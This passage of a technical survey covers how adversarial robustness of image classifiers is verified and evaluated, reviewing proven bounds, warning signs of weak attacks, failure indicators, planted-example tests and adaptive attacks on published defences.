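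Training for verification also lowers accuracy on harder datasets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best network by proven accuracy scored 34.58% under 200-step PGD, only 1.52 points above its proven lower bound of 33.06%. But it classified just 45.98% of unaltered images correctly, about 41 points less than the challenge network of Mądry and colleagues. That network was also about nine points more accurate under attack, but it has no comparable guarantee.

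Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues left lower bounds out of the *RobustBench* leaderboard. They argue that such bounds often greatly underestimate robustness unless certification was part of the training, and that attacks usually give a much closer estimate.

### Verifying adversarially trained networks in 2025 and 2026

Verifiers have since improved considerably on small adversarially trained networks. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces BICCOS, a verifier that splits the problem into cases and uses what it learns from cases it has ruled out to exclude others. It gives these results:

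| Adversarially trained network | Proven robust accuracy | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 75.5% | 76.5% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 49.0% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 48.5% | 49.5% | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 62.0% | 63.5% | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 54.5% | 65.0% | 10.5 |

On four of the five networks, the true robust accuracy is now known to within 1.5 points. On the fifth, CNN-B-Adv, two earlier verifiers had proved 47.5% and 49.0% of the images robust. BICCOS proved more but still left a tenth of the images undecided. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for those images, or they may be robust and the verifier can't prove it.

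The CIFAR-10 budget was almost certainly below the usual 8/255, because an upper bound of 65.0% at 8/255 would have beaten every network in the 2020 AutoAttack sweep, most of them far larger. A smaller budget makes verification easier because fewer ReLUs can switch. The narrow gaps between true robust accuracy and the attack figures may therefore be wider for the large residual networks on RobustBench at 8/255.

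A small perturbation budget can reverse the usual advantage of training for verification. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report that PGD training gave the best results on CIFAR-10, with 94% certification at small perturbations, while training on interval bounds gave almost no certification. The 94% is probably a share of the images the networks classified correctly, since even the top model on RobustBench gets only 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right. On MNIST, training on interval bounds worked, reaching 78% certified accuracy.

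Deshmukh and colleagues' system runs a fast attack first and uses the slower verifier only on images the attack fails to break, which made verification five times faster. They also applied it to models with 105.8 million parameters, but for aerospace logistics, so this doesn't show that a CIFAR-10 classifier of that size can be verified at 8/255.

Other work tries to improve existing verification methods. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to tighten the bounds on a network's inner layers with little computation. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) addresses the problem that a verifier may fail to prove a robust image is robust because its bounds are loose or don't match the training method. Verifiers can be pooled, as attacks can, because one valid proof is enough to count an image as robust.

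A proven lower bound on robustness strictly applies only to the arithmetic that the verifier models. A deployed network rounds its numbers, and its output can depend on their precision and on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits this by adding hidden detectors of these numerical differences to an MNIST network trained for provable robustness. One altered network had 98.11% accuracy on test images in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Leading verifiers did not cover all the ways such networks could run. These networks were sabotaged, and rounding is unlikely to cause failures this large by accident.

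## Checks that an attack has searched hard enough

Exact verification is impractical for most image classifiers, so researchers who report robust accuracy need other evidence that their attack was strong enough. Checks can reveal that an attack has failed, but they can't prove that it has found every error.

### Warning signs in the results

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018, all of them results that a working attack shouldn't produce. For example, a black-box attack shouldn't succeed more often than a white-box attack, because an attacker with the gradients can do everything that an attacker without them can. A larger perturbation budget also shouldn't make an attack less successful, because it includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows.

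Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs may not cover every case of masking, and the feature scattering network later showed none of the five. Several of the signs appear only when a second attack does better than the first, so they don't appear if both attacks are weak on the same network.

Carlini and colleagues included these signs in a longer checklist in 2019 and recommended comparing attacks image by image. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 50 of 100 images and a black-box attack breaks 30, including 10 that survived the gradient attack. The gradient attack has then missed at least 10 adversarial examples, which the totals alone wouldn't reveal. Those 10 images are a good place to look for the reason.

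Large budgets can be used to check an attack because robust accuracy has a known upper limit there. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image solid grey. The network gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should succeed on every image.

A 2019 defence by Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami, which combines several networks using error-correcting codes, failed this check because its accuracy was nearly 40% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. Verma and Swami nevertheless presented the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence of genuine robustness. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, looked for the fault in the code, and found a numerically unstable chain of logarithms and exponentials.

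Removing the unstable operations and switching to the CW loss brought accuracy below 20% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy fell below 5% when the attack targeted each wrong class, restarted five times and counted as successful if it fooled the classifier at any step. The original paper had reported 57%.

Carlini and colleagues say the items on their checklist are neither necessary nor sufficient. They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does not.

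An appendix to the defence paper *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers a checklist item by item, but shows how the exercise can become a formality. Its answer to the request for a precise threat model mostly lists things the defence doesn't contain, such as a detector or a denoiser, and leaves out what the attacker knows and how much they may change the input. The appendix reports a wide range of attacks, including PGD with 20 and 100 steps, transferred images, random search and an attack designed for the model. But it counts the CW attack as adaptive, whereas Carlini and colleagues use that word for attacks tailored to the defence.

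### Steps, step sizes and restarts

To check whether an attack has converged, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting its success rate against the number of steps, on at least a few images, and then doubling the steps. If the success rate rises, the attack hadn't converged. They estimate that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and they cite one 2018 paper in which even gradient descent needed a million steps. They also suggest using at least ten random starting points. They argue that stopping early is hard to justify because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

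In 2019, Tianyu Pang and colleagues proposed an ensemble defense and evaluated it without this check. Training encourages the networks to differ in how they spread probability over the wrong classes, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool them all. They reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), using attacks with only ten steps.

Two results made Tramèr and colleagues suspicious before they ran any experiments. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network (30.4% versus 27.8%). PGD also tended to do worse from a random start than from the original image, although restarts and random starts normally help.

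The step size probably explains the second oddity. Ten steps of $\epsilon/10$ cover exactly $\epsilon$, which is just enough to reach either edge of the allowed range from the original image. But a random start puts half of the pixel values more than $\epsilon$ from a given edge, so ten steps can't reach it.

Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages:

| Attack on the ensemble | Robust accuracy |
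|---|---|
| 10 steps of $\epsilon/10$, as published | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| More than 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three runs | 7% |
| A different attack added | 5% |
| The different attack repeated a few times | 0% |

A different attack, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it. Doubling the number of steps in the published attack would have immediately shown that it had not searched hard enough. But at 250 steps, the ensemble would have passed the same test with 10% accuracy, although it had no robustness.

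Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran a more careful saturation test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that ordinary networks rely partly on patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by tiny perturbations. To remove these patterns, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images using an adversarially trained network. For each image, they started from an unrelated image or from noise, then adjusted the pixels until the activations in the network's last hidden layer matched those for the original.

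They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images without adversarial training. It was about 48% accurate under attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, compared with 4.49% for a network trained the same way on the original images and 82.48% for an adversarially trained network.

To test the 48% figure, Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps, then 1,000 steps on the CW loss, and searched over step sizes for both. Accuracy fell by no more than 2% and levelled off at 48.27% under both losses. This rules out too few steps as the reason accuracy stayed near 48%, and the agreement between the losses makes a vanishing cross-entropy gradient an unlikely reason.

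These attacks run the same kind of search on two losses, although the paper describes them as diverse. It reports no black-box or targeted attacks in this test. The network's training is a better reason to believe the figure, because training that never uses attacks doesn't reward a network for making them fail. The paper's argument would also hold if the figure were off by several points, since the gap to the ordinary network is more than 40 points.

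Some plateaus are much further from the network's true robustness. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, attacked networks under the $\ell_2$ norm. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of small regions, and doesn't follow a loss gradient towards an error.

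In a given region, the attack approximately finds the closest point to the original image at which the label changes. It then picks a random point near the best solution so far and repeats the search in the region around that point. On MNIST, it tried up to 500 regions from each of five starting points. The attack needs full access to the network but no step size for moving the image.

These are the results for 500 MNIST images at an $\ell_2$ budget of 2:

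| Training | PGD-40, 10,000 restarts | Carlini-Wagner, 10,000 iterations | Carlini-Wagner, 100,000 iterations | Search over linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 67.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 68.0% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 53.6% | 65.2% | 64.4% | 3.2% |

The network in the bottom row is the MNIST challenge network of Mądry and colleagues, whose threshold filters probably mask its gradients under this norm. Running the Carlini-Wagner attack for ten times as many iterations found adversarial examples for four more images, while the search over linear regions found them for 306 more. A single run of PGD left 81.2% accuracy. Restarts lowered that figure, but even with 10,000 of them, PGD's estimate of the network's accuracy was still 50 percentage points too high.

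Croce and colleagues observe that gradient attacks under the $\ell_2$ norm do especially badly on networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but the evidence comes mainly from MNIST. On their CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack was never more than 1.8 points worse than the best attack. PGD did badly on these networks at the largest budget, but about equally so for both kinds of adversarial training. With 10,000 restarts, PGD left 32.4% accuracy on the $\ell_\infty$-trained network and 30.2% on the $\ell_2$-trained one, while Carlini-Wagner left 12.0% and 11.4% respectively.

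The search over linear regions is too slow for routine use. It took 150 hours for 500 CIFAR-10 images on one GPU, compared with 55 hours for the longer Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Indicators that an attack has failed

A final accuracy doesn't tell a researcher what went wrong during the search. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic tests that examine the search itself, each with a suggested remedy:

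| Problem | What triggers the indicator | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use a substitute for the faulty component when computing gradients |
| Noisy loss | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points |
| Discarded success | The search finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point |
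| Unfinished search | The loss is still improving near the end | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image fools a stand-in model but not the full defence | Attack the full defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

For the unfinished search, they treat the attack as lowering a loss and track $b_t$, the lowest value found by step $t$. With $n$ steps in total, they calculate how much of the overall improvement came in the last $k$:

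$$D = \frac{b_{n-k} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n}$$

The indicator uses $k = 10$ and triggers when $D$ is at least 1%. If 100 steps lower the loss from 5 to 1, and the last ten lower it by 0.1, then $D$ is 0.1/4, or 2.5%, and the attack needs more steps. On the ensemble from Pang and colleagues, $D$ was exactly 1. That attack had only ten steps, so the last ten were the whole attack, and the formula gives 1 whenever such an attack makes any progress.

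Pintor and colleagues found that a programming mistake made the PGD code in four popular attack libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) discard successful adversarial examples. Published results that used this code may have overstated robustness even when the search found such examples.

The original evaluations of seven defences, all flawed, each triggered at least one of the indicators in tests on 100 images per defence. Fixing the flaws lowered the defences' accuracy under attack from 32–95% to 0–9%. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network triggered none of the indicators under PGD-100 and kept 48% accuracy.

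The results for six newer image classifiers, most of them from RobustBench, are harder to interpret. All six triggered the dead-end indicator under Auto-PGD, and Pintor and colleagues called their evaluations unreliable. This is easy to believe for one of them, a network by David Stutz and colleagues. It kept 90% accuracy at 8/255, far above today's RobustBench record, and unlimited attacks failed on all ten images in the check.

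The alarm is less convincing for the other five networks. On the network by Carmon and colleagues, for example, unlimited attacks failed on three or four of the ten images, but later attacks have barely changed AutoAttack's figures for standard adversarially trained networks. An unlimited search can get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack limited to 8/255 would never enter, so its failure is weak evidence that the limited attack also failed to search properly. A single failure in ten images is also enough to raise the alarm.

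Some failures would probably trigger none of the indicators. For example, an attack that converges smoothly to a point the model classifies correctly, and so misses an adversarial example elsewhere, looks much like an attack that fails because no adversarial example exists. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, where passing every test doesn't prove that a program has no bugs.

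### Planting an adversarial example

Another approach is to give the attack a problem with a known answer. Carlini and colleagues had already suggested testing new attacks on deliberately broken networks. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the idea into a test that keeps most of the original defence. For each test image, it works as follows:

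1. Sample many points well inside the perturbation budget and at least one on its boundary.
2. Run them all through the defended network, up to but not including its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner points in one class and the boundary points in another. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from the original image.

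Every boundary point is now an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one. The test also scales the new layer's weights so that the new logits have a similar range to the original ones, because an unusual range can make an attack fail. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences whose original attacks had overestimated robustness, and it flagged 11. Two of these defences had not been broken before, and the test helped the researchers find out what was wrong.

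For one defence, by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left batch normalisation in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After this was fixed and PGD was raised from 20 steps to 75, the attack found the planted examples every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector, which the original attack did not target. An attack on both the classifier and the detector lowered accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

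The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted problem can't reveal this bug because the two-class network always classifies the original image correctly.

The other was for a defence by Zhang and Wang, evidently feature scattering. Random search found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be informative. Zimmermann and colleagues think many more inner points might have made it hard enough. The test may also have a more basic limit, because a two-class network has only one wrong class and an attack can't fail it by choosing a poor target. The test also removes any problem caused by the original last layer.

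The test's difficulty depends on where the new layer puts its decision boundary. Zimmermann and colleagues varied the boundary's position for a defence by Aamir Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack left this defence with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As they moved the boundary closer to the planted example, PGD and Auto-PGD found the example less often, while FAB still succeeded every time.

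They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. This favours the attack, since the researcher can keep adjusting the test until the attack passes. The safeguard is to give random search about as many tries as the attack. If random search does nearly as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack has searched hard enough.

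Stronger attacks can also fail the test. Attacks from AutoAttack sharply lowered the accuracy of two defences, one by Mustafa and colleagues and one by Zhang and Xu (apparently adversarial interpolation), but still missed too many planted examples to pass. Adversarial interpolation may therefore be even less robust than its AutoAttack result suggests.

### Attacks designed for one defence

Adaptive attacks go further than checks on a standard attack, because the attacker designs the attack after studying the defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tested against such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose 13 of the newer defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one.

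They begin by reading the paper and the code for reasons the original attack might have failed. They then write the simplest loss that might work, run gradient descent on it and use each failure to improve the next attempt. The final attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers, which had often reused a technique that had broken an earlier defence and not adapted it to the new one.

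The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always corresponds to a stronger attack. A loss can be easy to optimise without being consistent, in which case even a perfect search can fail to find misclassified inputs.

An attack can still succeed when its loss isn't consistent. The defence EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which use low-precision arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which isn't a consistent loss because fooling two of the networks is enough to defeat the vote. Still, 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, while the original paper had reported 13.5% at the much larger budget of 0.1.

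A weak attack can harm training as well as evaluation. Researchers often combine a new defence with adversarial training, expecting the combination to be stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the new component makes the training attack fail, the network trains on nearly harmless images, much as it does after FGSM training collapses.

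An adaptive attack depends on the skill and effort of the person who designs it and has no obvious stopping point, so a failed attack is hard to interpret, especially when the defence's own designers ran it. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the code and trained weights so that others can try. This also saves others from having to re-implement the defence. When Athalye and colleagues examined defences in 2018, they spent five times as long re-implementing them as attacking them.

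### Reporting practice in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers, such as *MemLoss*, still cite flat step curves as evidence against gradient masking, although the longer runs follow the gradient of the same loss. Most of the recent papers discussed here also report AutoAttack, but some shorten it to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses 40 steps instead of 100, which also changes the earlier steps because Auto-PGD sets its checkpoints as fractions of the total. A 40-step run can first halve its step size at step 9 instead of step 22, so it spends less than half as long exploring with large steps.

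The half-point gap between the paper's figures and RobustBench's is too small to show how much the shorter runs missed, because random sampling alone gives a standard error of about one point with 2,500 test images. Rerunning the full attack on only the images that survived the shorter runs would show how much they missed without repeating the whole test.

Software, including Talluri's *AUTO-ART*, now automates some of the checks. AutoAttack warns the user about random outputs and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a result when Square Attack finds more errors than the gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, a 2021 system by Chengyuan Yao and colleagues that tries many combinations of attack settings and losses. It outperforms AutoAttack but needs much more computation. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy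 would have worked on all 13 defences they studied.
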